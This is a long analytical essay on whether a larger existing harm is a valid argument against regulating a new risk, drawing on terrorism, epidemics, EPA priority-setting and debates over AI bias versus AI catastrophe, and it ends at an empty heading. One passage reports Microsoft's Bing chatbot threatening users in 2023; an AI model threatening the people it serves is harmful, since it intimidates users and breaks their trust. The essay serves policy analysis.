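# When a larger existing harm is a valid argument against regulating a new risk

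## What the argument says and what it would have to show

People who oppose a rule on a new danger often point to a larger harm that is already happening and conclude that the rule is a mistake, or at least a poor use of time. This argument has a long history in debates about terrorism, disease and chemicals, and it is now common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI).

The best-known example compares deaths from terrorism with drownings in bathtubs. In *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, Mueller and Stewart write that Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By comparison, 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs in 2011. They conclude that limited funds should go to hazards that do far more damage.

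In January 2020, KFF Health News' *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* made the same comparison with influenza, describing it as a far greater threat to Americans than the new coronavirus. Flu had killed 6,600 Americans that winter, while the coronavirus had killed 26 people worldwide. A professor of preventive medicine called the new risk "trivial".

The AI version of the argument contrasts biased algorithms, which harm people now, with an AI catastrophe, which so far is a forecast. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, Buolamwini (2023) wrote that systems causing demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real".

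Call the existing harm X: it is already happening, and people can count at least part of its toll. Call the new risk Y: a possible harm from something recent, with little or no record of damage so far. (Terrorism fits loosely. It is old, and the new risk is the much bigger attack that people fear next.)

### The steps

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. X is larger than Y.
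2. Effort spent on Y is lost to X.
3. That effort would do more good on X.
4. So governments should not regulate Y.

"Effort" covers money, staff time, legislative time and public attention.

Nearly all the discussion is about step 1, but step 4 does not follow from it. The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, calls the bare inference the sheer size fallacy: people accept X, Y is a smaller risk than X, so people should accept Y. In one of his examples, from the excerpts that Curry (2013) published under the same title, workers must supposedly accept a chemical exposure because lightning is more dangerous. Hansson argues that a comparison of risks can guide a decision directly only when the things compared are alternatives in that decision, and nobody is choosing between the chemical and lightning. Someone deciding on a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides, or with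 ways of doing without one.

The argument about X and Y is slightly stronger than the one Hansson criticizes. That argument starts from a risk that people tolerate, whereas someone who brings up biased algorithms usually wants something done about them. Steps 2 and 3, if true, would also meet his condition, because X and Y are alternatives in the same decision when a committee has time for only one bill. But the relevant comparison is then between what the committee could achieve on each, and the sizes of X and Y matter less. The National Academies' *Improving Risk Communication* makes a similar point about officials in general, who need to know how much each available option would reduce a hazard.

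Without steps 2 and 3, the argument would also rule out far too much. Mueller and Stewart report that cancer killed 589,000 Americans in 2015 and traffic accidents killed 33,736 in 2014, so step 1 alone would bar any regulation of traffic until someone had dealt with cancer. The columnist Jonah Goldberg, whom Mother Jones quotes, imagined telling Black Lives Matter that more people die in bathtubs and swimming pools than in unwarranted police killings. That may well be true, but it is plainly a bad reply. A harm's role in the argument can also change. Omaar (2022), in *AI Alarmism is a Distraction*, complained that alarm about biased algorithms was diverting attention from more insidious causes of unfair decisions. Within a year or so, people were saying that talk of catastrophe distracted from biased algorithms, which had become the established harm.

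People can agree on the numbers and still draw opposite conclusions. In *Terrorists more of a threat than slippery bathtubs?*, Kristof compared 464 deaths in bathtubs with 17 from terrorism, but added that this was no reason to relax vigilance, because terrorists might one day get far worse weapons.

People who make this argument usually leave steps 2 and 3 unstated. The influenza article contains neither; it advised readers to get a flu shot and to take the coronavirus seriously too. Writers on AI are more likely to assert step 2. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick told Mills (2026) that a focus on extinction crowds out subjects such as the effect of AI on jobs. He did not claim that an hour of attention to jobs would do more good than an hour of attention to extinction, which step 3 requires.

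The most careful reconstruction of the argument has the same gap. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects the argument from the press and sets it out in premises. Its version lists four effects of talk about AI extinction: more hype and investment, technology executives who dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves, companies that frame public discussion around the future, and politicians who do the same with their bills. It concludes that such talk distracts from today's real harms. This reconstruction covers step 2 and its supporting evidence, but it has no premise about how much good the recovered attention would do and no conclusion about regulating the new risk.

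An unstated premise is also easy to reject. Price and Connelly (2023) answered an editorial in the journal *Nature* against AI "doomsday" talk. In *Nature and the Machines*, they said that critics of such talk seem to assume, absurdly, that people cannot worry about two things at once. If people can, and lose little by doing so, step 2 fails and the size of X is irrelevant.

### Risk, expected loss and baseline

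Part of the trouble is that "risk" has several meanings. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five technical ones, including an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, and its probability. Professional risk analysts mostly use a fourth, the probability of the event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. The European Commission's *Article 3* page for the EU's AI Act gives a similar legal definition, the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them.

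Severity is how bad the outcome would be if it happened, and analysts often count it in deaths, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Expected loss is the sum, over all the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm:

expected loss = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

The baseline is what would happen anyway, if the new thing were absent or the government made no rule.

An invented case shows how these fit together. X kills 400 people a year. Y is an industrial accident that would kill 50,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, so its expected loss is 0.001 × 50,000, or 50 deaths a year. A new technology causes part of that risk. Without the technology, older causes would still produce such an accident with a chance of 1 in 2,500 a year, which gives a baseline of 20 expected deaths a year. The technology adds the other 30, which is the most that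 any rule on it can prevent.

X is eight times larger than Y here, so step 1 is true. Suppose a regulator has one spare team for a year, and earlier programmes have already made the easiest improvements on X, so the team could prevent only 4 of the 400 deaths. If the team worked on a rule for the technology instead, the rule would halve what the technology adds to Y and so prevent 15 expected deaths. Step 3 is therefore false, because the return on effort, meaning the harm that the next unit of money or time prevents, is almost four times higher on the smaller problem.

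Step 3 would be true if the team could prevent 40 deaths on X, because its year would then do more good there than on Y. Whether the rule is a mistake would still depend on how much of the team's time would otherwise have gone to X. If all of it would have, the rule prevents 15 deaths but leads to 40 that the team would have prevented. If only a fifth would have, the rule prevents 15 and leads to 8. This fraction is the displacement share, and with these figures the rule does harm on balance only when the share is above 37.5 per cent.

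In general, write r_X and r_Y for the returns on effort and s for the displacement share. Steps 2 and 3 together count against a rule on Y only if

s × r_X > r_Y.

The inequality leaves out the burden of the rule on the people who must obey it and whatever good the rest of the effort would have done elsewhere. A full accounting would include both. The size of X is not part of the inequality. The best reason to mention it is that a large X may well offer more chances to do good with little effort.

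Expected loss has critics, including Hansson, who compares a 0.001 probability that 50 people die with a 0.1 probability that one person dies. The expected losses are 0.05 and 0.1 deaths, so by that measure the second option is twice as bad. Someone who chose the lower expected loss in thousands of such cases would very probably end up with fewer deaths, but Hansson sees no compelling reason to go by the average in a single choice about a rare event. Expected loss is still the most convenient common measure for X and Y, but anyone who uses it needs to defend that choice.

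### What "larger" can mean

Step 1 has a second weakness, which is that "larger" has at least four senses.

X may be more frequent. In the United States, an average of more than one person a day drowns in a bathtub, while some years pass without a deadly terrorist attack.

Or X may be better documented without being larger. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each with 1,000 people exposed to it and each causing disease in an extra five of them (0.5 per cent). The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. Statisticians can see the increase, but nobody can tell which patients owe their illness to the chemical. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, an increase that cannot be distinguished from random variation. All three cause the same number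 of extra cases, and only the baseline differs, but anyone who ranked them by the evidence would put the first at the top and might leave out the third.

X may be greater in total over some period, and the choice of period can determine which harm ranks higher. In Mueller and Stewart's table, terrorism in the United States killed an average of 8 people a year from 2002 to 2016 and 74 a year from 1970 to 2016, but 2,982 in 2001. Bathtub deaths exceed the first two figures and fall far below the third. The influenza comparison also used totals, when the new disease was only a few weeks old. The article noted that nobody yet knew how easily the new virus spread.

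Finally, X may be greater in expectation. This sense matters most for a decision about the future, but it is the hardest to establish because it requires a probability for something with hardly any record. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Taken at face value, with eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million expected deaths, and no present harm from AI comes near it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, replies that the number seems plucked out of thin air. If Ball is right, the estimate of expected deaths is worthless, but then nobody has shown that X is greater in expectation either, only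 that it is better documented.

### Four conclusions from one comparison

People draw at least four conclusions from comparing X and Y, and a premise that supports one may not support another.

The bluntest version is that governments should never regulate Y. For that, the inequality above has to hold for every possible measure against Y, including the first and cheapest, and keep holding as Y changes. A single cheap rule would refute it by doing more good than the least useful money now spent on X. The AI writers who put present harms first generally do not go this far. Mollick thinks people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, and Buolamwini does not oppose preventing the creation of fatal AI systems.

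A more modest conclusion is that governments should hold Y to the standard they apply to X. Mueller and Stewart, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), want officials to handle terrorism much as they handle other hazards. In an extract on Schneier's blog, *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, they report that regulators in several countries treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000, as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million or 1 in 2 million as acceptable. The yearly risk of death from terrorism in the United States from 2002 to 2016 was about 1 in 39 million. This argument from consistency needs neither step 2 nor step 3, because it would apply even to a government with unlimited staff. It does need a standard that is right for X and also right for Y. Hansson's *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives one reason to doubt this, since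 two risks of equal size may not be equally acceptable if people endanger themselves in one case and somebody else in the other. Thresholds in deaths per year also require a death rate, which a new risk does not have yet. In *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, a checklist for people about to compare two risks in public, Sandman (1993) asks whether the comparison is an attempt to pre-empt the decision about what is acceptable.

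Others oppose a rule on Y because the rule itself would make X worse. This is a risk trade-off, in which reducing one risk directly increases another. The National Academies' example is pesticides, which have their own hazards but have also made wholesome food more available. This argument has to show that the rule would increase the harm from X, and by how much. It doesn't require X to be larger than Y or effort to be scarce. In the invented case, a rule that prevented 15 expected deaths from Y but raised X's death toll from 400 to 420 would be a bad rule, and it would be just as bad if it raised the toll from 1 to 21.

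Another version of the argument is that policymakers should deal with X first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that, with resources shrinking, policymakers and researchers should give most of their time to more urgent AI risks, though somebody must eventually face the existential ones. This conclusion depends on steps 2 and 3, and also on the premise that Y will still be manageable after X has been dealt with. Hansson's list of fallacies includes putting off a decision because more knowledge is on the way, when the problem may grow in the meantime. Brookings does supply the premise. It held in July 2025 that there was plenty of time, because no evidence showed that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

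## The case for dealing with documented harms first

People who want governments to deal with X first usually start by citing its size, but they have better reasons, which concern what a record of harm makes possible. Some of these reasons support step 3, the claim that effort does more good on X.

### Remedies and victims

When people can count a harm, they can find out whether a remedy works. If a city rebuilds its road junctions and crashes do not fall, the engineers learn this within a few years and can try something else. Regulators can't correct a rule on a rare event this way. The invented industrial accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and suppose a rule cuts that to 7 in 10,000. The probability of ten years without an accident is 99.0 per cent without the rule and 99.3 per cent if the rule works as planned. The regulator would learn almost nothing from ten years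 without an accident, so a useless rule could stay in force for decades. Engineers can test some of what the rule requires, such as whether a safety valve closes, but they can't check how many deaths the rule prevents.

The best argument for dealing with documented harms first is probably that a regulator who can drop failed remedies will get more out of the same staff, whether X is large or small.

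The victims of X also exist, and they have claims now. Someone arrested after a faulty face-recognition match can say who harmed them and what would put it right. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, though other considerations can sometimes override it. On this view, whoever imposes a risk must justify exposing that particular person to it, and a large total benefit to society is not enough. This principle might support giving existing victims priority.

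But a right not to be exposed to risk also protects the people whom the new risk endangers. A rule made today on the existing harm mostly protects future victims, and nobody can identify them yet either. The claims of existing victims are a strong reason to compensate them and to switch off a system that keeps misidentifying people, but a weaker reason to spend the whole prevention budget on the existing harm.

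### What alarms people and what harms them

Another reason is that public concern is a poor guide to danger, so a government that follows it will spend too much on vivid threats. The best-known evidence is *Unfinished Business* (1987), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study for which about 75 of the agency's managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems in 1986 and 1987. Morgenstern, who headed the office that published the study, described its method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). Staff ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, ecological damage and "welfare" damage such as poor visibility, and did not try to combine the four rankings. They considered only the risk that remained with existing controls in place.

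EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) compared EPA staff's rankings with the public's, which came from opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. The last column gives Morgenstern's account of the agency's effort.

| Problem | Remaining risk, according to EPA staff | Public's ranking, out of 15 | EPA's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | 1st (as "chemical waste disposal") | High |
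| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | 6th | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10th | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | 15th | Low |

In the polls, 76 per cent of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 per cent thought they lived close enough to toxic waste for it to threaten their health. Morgenstern concluded that EPA's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the estimated risks. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the agency's Science Advisory Board reviewed the work and agreed that the resources spent on a problem had little to do with the risk it posed.

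For indoor air pollution and workers' exposure, this is good evidence that familiar harms get less attention than dramatic ones. Global warming does not fit that pattern, because it was a new risk at the time, with most of its damage still to come, and the public ranked it last. EPA's staff ranked it high because it might affect the entire world. According to EPA Journal, people probably ranked it low because its consequences lay in the future and outside ordinary experience, and because it had too many causes for there to be an obvious culprit. So a new risk can get too little attention as easily as too much. The advisory board complained that EPA had made very little effort to anticipate problems.

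The study doesn't establish step 3 either. Staff estimated how much risk remained, but not what could be done about it or at what cost. Morgenstern acknowledged this and added that some risks, such as industrial water pollution, were probably low only because the agency had worked hard on them. He suspected that money would do more good on the neglected problems, since the first measures against a serious risk are usually the most cost-effective. If he was right, that is a reason to spend on neglected problems in general, including new ones.

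Stephen Breyer, who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, turned this mismatch into a general criticism of risk regulation. Zubler (1994), in a review of Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, lists the three faults he found: regulators pursue their own task further than is sensible, risks reach their agenda almost by accident, and different agencies put very different values on a life. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion for each death averted. At a New Hampshire waste dump, in a swamp where no children were eating dirt, spending an extra $9.3 million raised the number of days a year that children could safely eat the dirt from 70 to 245.

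In the "vicious circle", public misperception leads Congress to overreact, which, because the science is uncertain, leads to further distrust. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies. Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Hansson instead objects to a single standard for the whole of society because safety in each field is connected to other matters. Road safety, for example, depends on town planning.

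Breyer's examples support the documented-harms view less than they appear to. The dump was an existing problem with a programme and a budget, and the money was wasted on cleaning up the last few per cent. The EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, told EPA Journal that the last five per cent of pollution control is usually the hardest and most expensive. Anyone who followed Breyer's advice would move money to wherever it prevented more harm, which might well mean moving it from an old problem to a new one.

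### Dread and the roads after 11 September

Death tolls predict public concern badly. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) reported that people also judge a hazard by how much dread it arouses and whether it could kill many people at once. The more dread a hazard arouses, the more strictly people want governments to regulate it.

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated the harm this kind of fear caused after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He hypothesised that some Americans avoided flying, drove instead and died on the road. Air travel fell by 20 per cent in October 2001 compared with a year earlier. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance driving, had been growing by about 1 per cent a year but grew by 5.2 per cent in the last three months of 2001. The extra driving and deaths faded after about twelve months.

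Gigerenzer's baseline was the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000, plus nine because the early months of 2001 had run slightly above that average. Over the year from October 2001, the country had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

He stresses that this is an estimate from a study that could not control for every other explanation, such as new security checks that made flying more of a nuisance. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and published figures for October to December 2001 alone run from 353 to 1,018 deaths. Dread does not always have this effect. After bombs killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and fatal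 road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism.

Even so, the American figures are the best evidence that fear of a vivid danger can cause deaths from a familiar one. But they concern travellers' private decisions, which a regulator is not bound to repeat. They also don't show that dread is simply a mistake. Research in Slovic's tradition finds that the public has a richer idea of risk than most experts, which includes catastrophic potential and the interests of future generations. EPA's task force deliberately ignored such qualities, along with whether people had chosen a risk or could control it. Part of the gap between the two rankings therefore arises because the public and the task force were measuring different things.

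### The same argument about AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu made this argument about AI in the *Washington Post* in 2021. He wrote that people should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He described lost jobs, the surveillance of Uyghurs in China and damage to democratic debate, and ended by advising readers to recognize these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

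The Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* objects that the conclusion does not follow. Nobody would argue that because climate change is worsening wildfires now, it cannot cause famines later. The objection is fair, although Acemoglu did give one reason to discount the future danger. He claimed that AI could do nothing close to true reasoning, which has since become less plausible.

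The post also questioned the evidence for existing harm. Acemoglu called job losses the most ominous effect of existing AI and cited one of his own papers. It found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for other kinds of work, but detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. The leading example of a present harm in 2021 was therefore partly a forecast. Astral Codex Ten thought AI probably would cause unemployment soon, and denied only that anyone had yet shown it.

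Others who hold this view say more about the companies. In March 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and three co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They wanted attention on what the companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI is causing now. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a similar case that year. In October Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, argued in *The Atlantic* that AI's present matters more than its imagined future. Buolamwini's argument is closer to the point about victims. Ball and Mollick were still making versions of the case in 2026.

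The suspicion about companies is plausible, because a firm owes nobody compensation for a future catastrophe it warns about, but it might owe compensation to job applicants its software wrongly rejects. If such warnings lead officials to consult the firms about the future and leave their present products alone, then step 2 holds, because effort on Y does reduce effort on X. (Researchers have tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people.) But a company can profit from a true warning, so its motive is not evidence that Y is small. Companies have also profited from the opposite tactic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how tobacco and fossil-fuel interests delayed regulation for years by insisting that the evidence was not good enough yet.

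### Does a better record mean a larger harm?

Everything so far concerns documented harms. Step 1 requires the existing harm to be larger, and inferring that from the record assumes that the amount of documentation roughly reflects the size of the harm.

The amount of evidence about a harm may reflect how serious it is, because people tend to look first where things seem worst. But it also depends on earlier decisions about where to look. Morgenstern noted that an established programme collects monitoring data and engineering studies, which its staff can then use to justify more spending. Staff working on an emerging problem have no such data, so they have trouble making their case. His colleagues had this difficulty with hazardous air pollutants. They had reasonably good data on about 30 chemicals, but hundreds or even thousands of others might also have been hazardous. They could not tell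 whether the 30 were only a small part of the problem or whether the agency had sensibly studied the worst ones first, so they had to use their judgement.

Some harms go undocumented even when people look for them. In Hansson's example, a chemical raises the lung cancer rate from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, which adds five cases to the 100 expected among 1,000 people. Chance alone commonly moves that count by nine or ten, enough to hide the extra five. A larger study reduces the effect of chance, but exposed people may also smoke more or live in dirtier air, and a small increase from the chemical is hard to separate from the effects of those differences. As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, epidemiologists can reliably detect only an increase of about 10 per cent or more over the usual rate.

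If 10 per cent of people get a deadly disease anyway, a 10 per cent increase means one extra death for every 100 people exposed, and studies may miss anything smaller. Yet proposals for when a deadly risk is too small to worry about usually set the limit at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. The smallest risk that studies can detect is therefore 100 to 10,000 times larger than what people regard as minor. If 10 million people used Hansson's chemical, it would cause 50,000 cases of cancer, possibly without anyone ever noticing.

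This blind spot affects existing harms as much as new ones. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making hostile statements about a group, because such statements are easy to spot. The same model may still describe people from that group in subtly different terms, which is much harder to measure. A policy of putting documented harms first would tend to prioritise fixing the hostile statements over the subtler bias, even if the subtler bias affected far more decisions.

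The record can be misleading when a harm is unprecedented. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful flights encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings before its tenth, on which it was destroyed. Not every new technology will fail this way, but a short clean record is weak evidence about rare failures, for the same reason that ten years without an incident are weak evidence that a rule works.

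### How much evidence a rule needs

People who put documented harms first often also assume that a risk should not be regulated until it is proven. Hansson calls this the proof-seeking fallacy in a 2004 list of fallacies that also includes the sheer size fallacy. It is the inference that because nobody has scientifically proved something dangerous, nobody should act against it.

Hansson's explanation in *Seven Myths of Risk* is that scientists and regulators make different decisions. Scientists decide what to accept as established knowledge, which a textbook could state without reservation, so they have good reason to demand strong proof. Regulators decide whether the signs of danger justify action, and the right amount of proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a chemical kills 100 people a year, and that replacing it would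 use money that could save five people elsewhere. A textbook should not say that the chemical is deadly, but the regulator should replace it because the expected loss is 30 deaths a year. Hansson adds that a cautious regulator still needs science and should weigh different kinds of evidence as a scientist would, but needs less evidence to act.

The main dispute of this kind about AI began with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most capable models. The newsletter Transformer observed at the time that calls for "evidence-based policy" had suddenly multiplied, often from people who doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence.

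In September 2024, seventeen researchers published the most careful version of the demand, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation on poorly understood risks may do more harm than good. They also expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and wanted tests and incident reports that would give early warning.

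Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a rule-maker who relies on it will systematically neglect certain problems. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Large technology companies also pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had industry affiliations that the statement did not disclose. That is a reason to read the statement warily, but it does not affect the statement's argument.

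Casper and colleagues mainly propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen, including registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. If a government sets the registration threshold badly, some companies will fill in forms unnecessarily, a burden they consider negligible.

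The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only before highly committal policy, and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. By July 2025 all seventeen of them, with three others, were recommending that governments require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release and protect independent researchers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which rules count as highly committal.

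Critics of regulation say the evidence is too thin for present harms such as AI bias as well as for new risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, made the claim about bias in a remark that Casper and colleagues quote: "There really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination." Someone who dismisses catastrophic risks for lack of proof can say little to Helberg except that the evidence of discrimination is stronger.

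Casper and colleagues answer objections about the burden on developers and about regulation expanding beyond its original scope. They don't discuss the time officials would need to read all the documents, which is the burden that matters most to someone who wants to put X first. But their fifteen rules are not tied to any particular risk. A system of incident reports would collect cases of fraud and wrongful decisions as well as near-disasters, so officials would spend at least some of their time on X.

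## The case for weighing rare catastrophes by their size

Some hazards do most of their harm in a few terrible years. People who hold the second view think a count of deaths in ordinary years is the wrong measure, because it leaves that harm out.

Suppose X kills 40,000 people every year, and Y has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million. Y's expected loss is 0.001 × 100 million, or 100,000 deaths a year, two and a half times the toll of X. But the probability of twenty years without the catastrophe is 0.999²⁰, or 98 per cent. After twenty such years, accurate records would show 800,000 deaths from X and none from Y, and anyone who inferred from them that X had the larger expected loss would be wrong.

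The difficulty in real cases is that nobody knows the 1 in 1,000.

### What a clean record can show

Years without a disaster do give some information about its probability. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After four clean years the limit is about 53 per cent, and after twenty it is about 14 per cent. Bringing it down to 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 clean years. Doctors have a shortcut for the same calculation, which is to divide 3 by the number of patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications. The shortcut works only for more than about 30 cases. With four cases it would give 75 per cent instead of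 about 53.

The 53 per cent is an upper limit on the chance that a four-year-old technology will cause a disaster next year, not an estimate of that chance. Four years without a disaster can't rule out much by themselves. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused them in 0.15 per cent of patients. The shortcut gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the new agent, twelve times the old rate, although nothing suggests that the new agent is worse. If doctors start by assuming that it is probably much like the old one, and then take account of the 167 patients, their best estimate is 0.022 per cent.

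Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as a "conservative" figure in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder came to 1.8 per cent using the upper limit as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3 per cent using the best estimate, so the seemingly cautious choice made a dangerous condition look less likely. A regulator who uses a worst-case probability for Y can make the same kind of mistake by taking staff away from X because of a figure that nobody believes.

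The answer depends heavily on what people assume before they look at the record, and a new technology may have no older agent to compare it with.

The formula also assumes that the probability of disaster is the same every year and that the years are independent. The first assumption fails for a fast-changing technology, because the years without a disaster belong to earlier and usually weaker versions. If the probability doubled every year and reached certainty in the fifth, there would still be a 31 per cent chance of four clean years beforehand, so a clean record of that length puts no useful limit on the risk in the following year. Safety may improve instead, in which case the old record overstates the risk. The second assumption fails when the years share a hidden cause. If every version of a system has the same flaw, and the flaw matters only in conditions that have not yet arisen,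 twenty years of use provide much less evidence than twenty independent tests.

### Heavy tails

A harm is heavy-tailed when a few very large events account for most of its total toll. Epidemics are heavy-tailed, unlike road deaths, whose total next year will be close to this year's. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because of a few enormous ones such as the Black Death.

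For harms like this, the recorded average is usually too low. In 98 per cent of twenty-year periods, the average toll of the imaginary Y is zero. In nearly all the others, it is 5 million a year, fifty times the true figure. The errors cancel out over all possible periods, but people observe only one, in which Y will almost certainly look harmless.

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the largest epidemics. On this curve, the probability that an epidemic kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), and they estimated ξ at 1.62, so an epidemic ten times as deadly is about a quarter as likely. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds more to the expected toll than the one before, which makes the average mathematically infinite. But no epidemic can kill more people than there are. With the toll capped at the world's population of 7.7 billion, the average came to 7 million deaths,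 about 40 per cent more than the average in the record. They conclude that policymakers can't compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders.

The result depends on the choice of curve. Corral's *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) showed that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, could explain the same data equally well. In his tests, the power law did about as well as the log-normal only among the 21 largest epidemics. This is a serious objection to the infinite average but a much weaker one to the practical conclusion, because a log-normal curve is also heavy-tailed. Corral's fitted curve has an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, or about 14 million with the population cap, both well above 4.9 million.

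The range from 7 million to 25 million is also a problem for the second view. If 2,500 years of data can't settle the average to within a factor of three, expected loss is an unreliable basis for a budget. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, accepts this and advises against basing decisions about pandemics on an expected average or any single estimate. He and Cirillo would plan for the extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest sea levels rather than the average ones. This is good advice for someone who has already decided to build a dyke, but it is less useful to a legislature dividing its budget between dykes and road safety.

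### Lives that nobody expects to lose

Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that societies usually neglect harms like Y even when the expected number of deaths is the same as for X. We can predict roughly how many people X will kill next year, though not who they will be. Y will most likely kill nobody, but there is a small chance that it will kill a great many people.

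Lipsitch and colleagues give two main reasons why rare catastrophes are neglected. Common statistical methods tend to underestimate low probabilities, and people can have rational incentives to treat such risks as smaller than they are. In their example, an official with a four-year term has a 99.6 per cent chance of leaving office before any catastrophe, even if the official does nothing about the risk. They see no ethical reason to give the lives at risk less protection. They add that deaths one decision-maker can't predict may be predictable for a whole society. One factory will probably never have a fatal explosion, but a country with thousands of factories can expect some. The government could then correct the neglect through regulation or compulsory liability insurance, which would make each factory pay for its risk every year.

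This works well for factories, but not for the largest catastrophes. There is only one world, so disasters that kill 100 million people never average out to a steady yearly death toll, and no insurer could pay for one.

Governments can neglect an existing harm in the same way if it becomes rare. *Pandemic risk*, which recommends that governments plan by expected loss, gives the example of malaria. As control programmes succeed, the disease becomes less visible, and some governments may have cut the programmes too early. The opposite mistake is common after a disaster. *High impact low probability events*, a 2026 review, describes people who overestimate the risk of a catastrophe just after seeing a similar one, as well as homeowners in flood-prone areas who don't buy insurance. The second view therefore doesn't imply that governments always spend too little on rare events, since they may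 well spend too much on the kind that happened most recently.

### Terrorism and bathtubs

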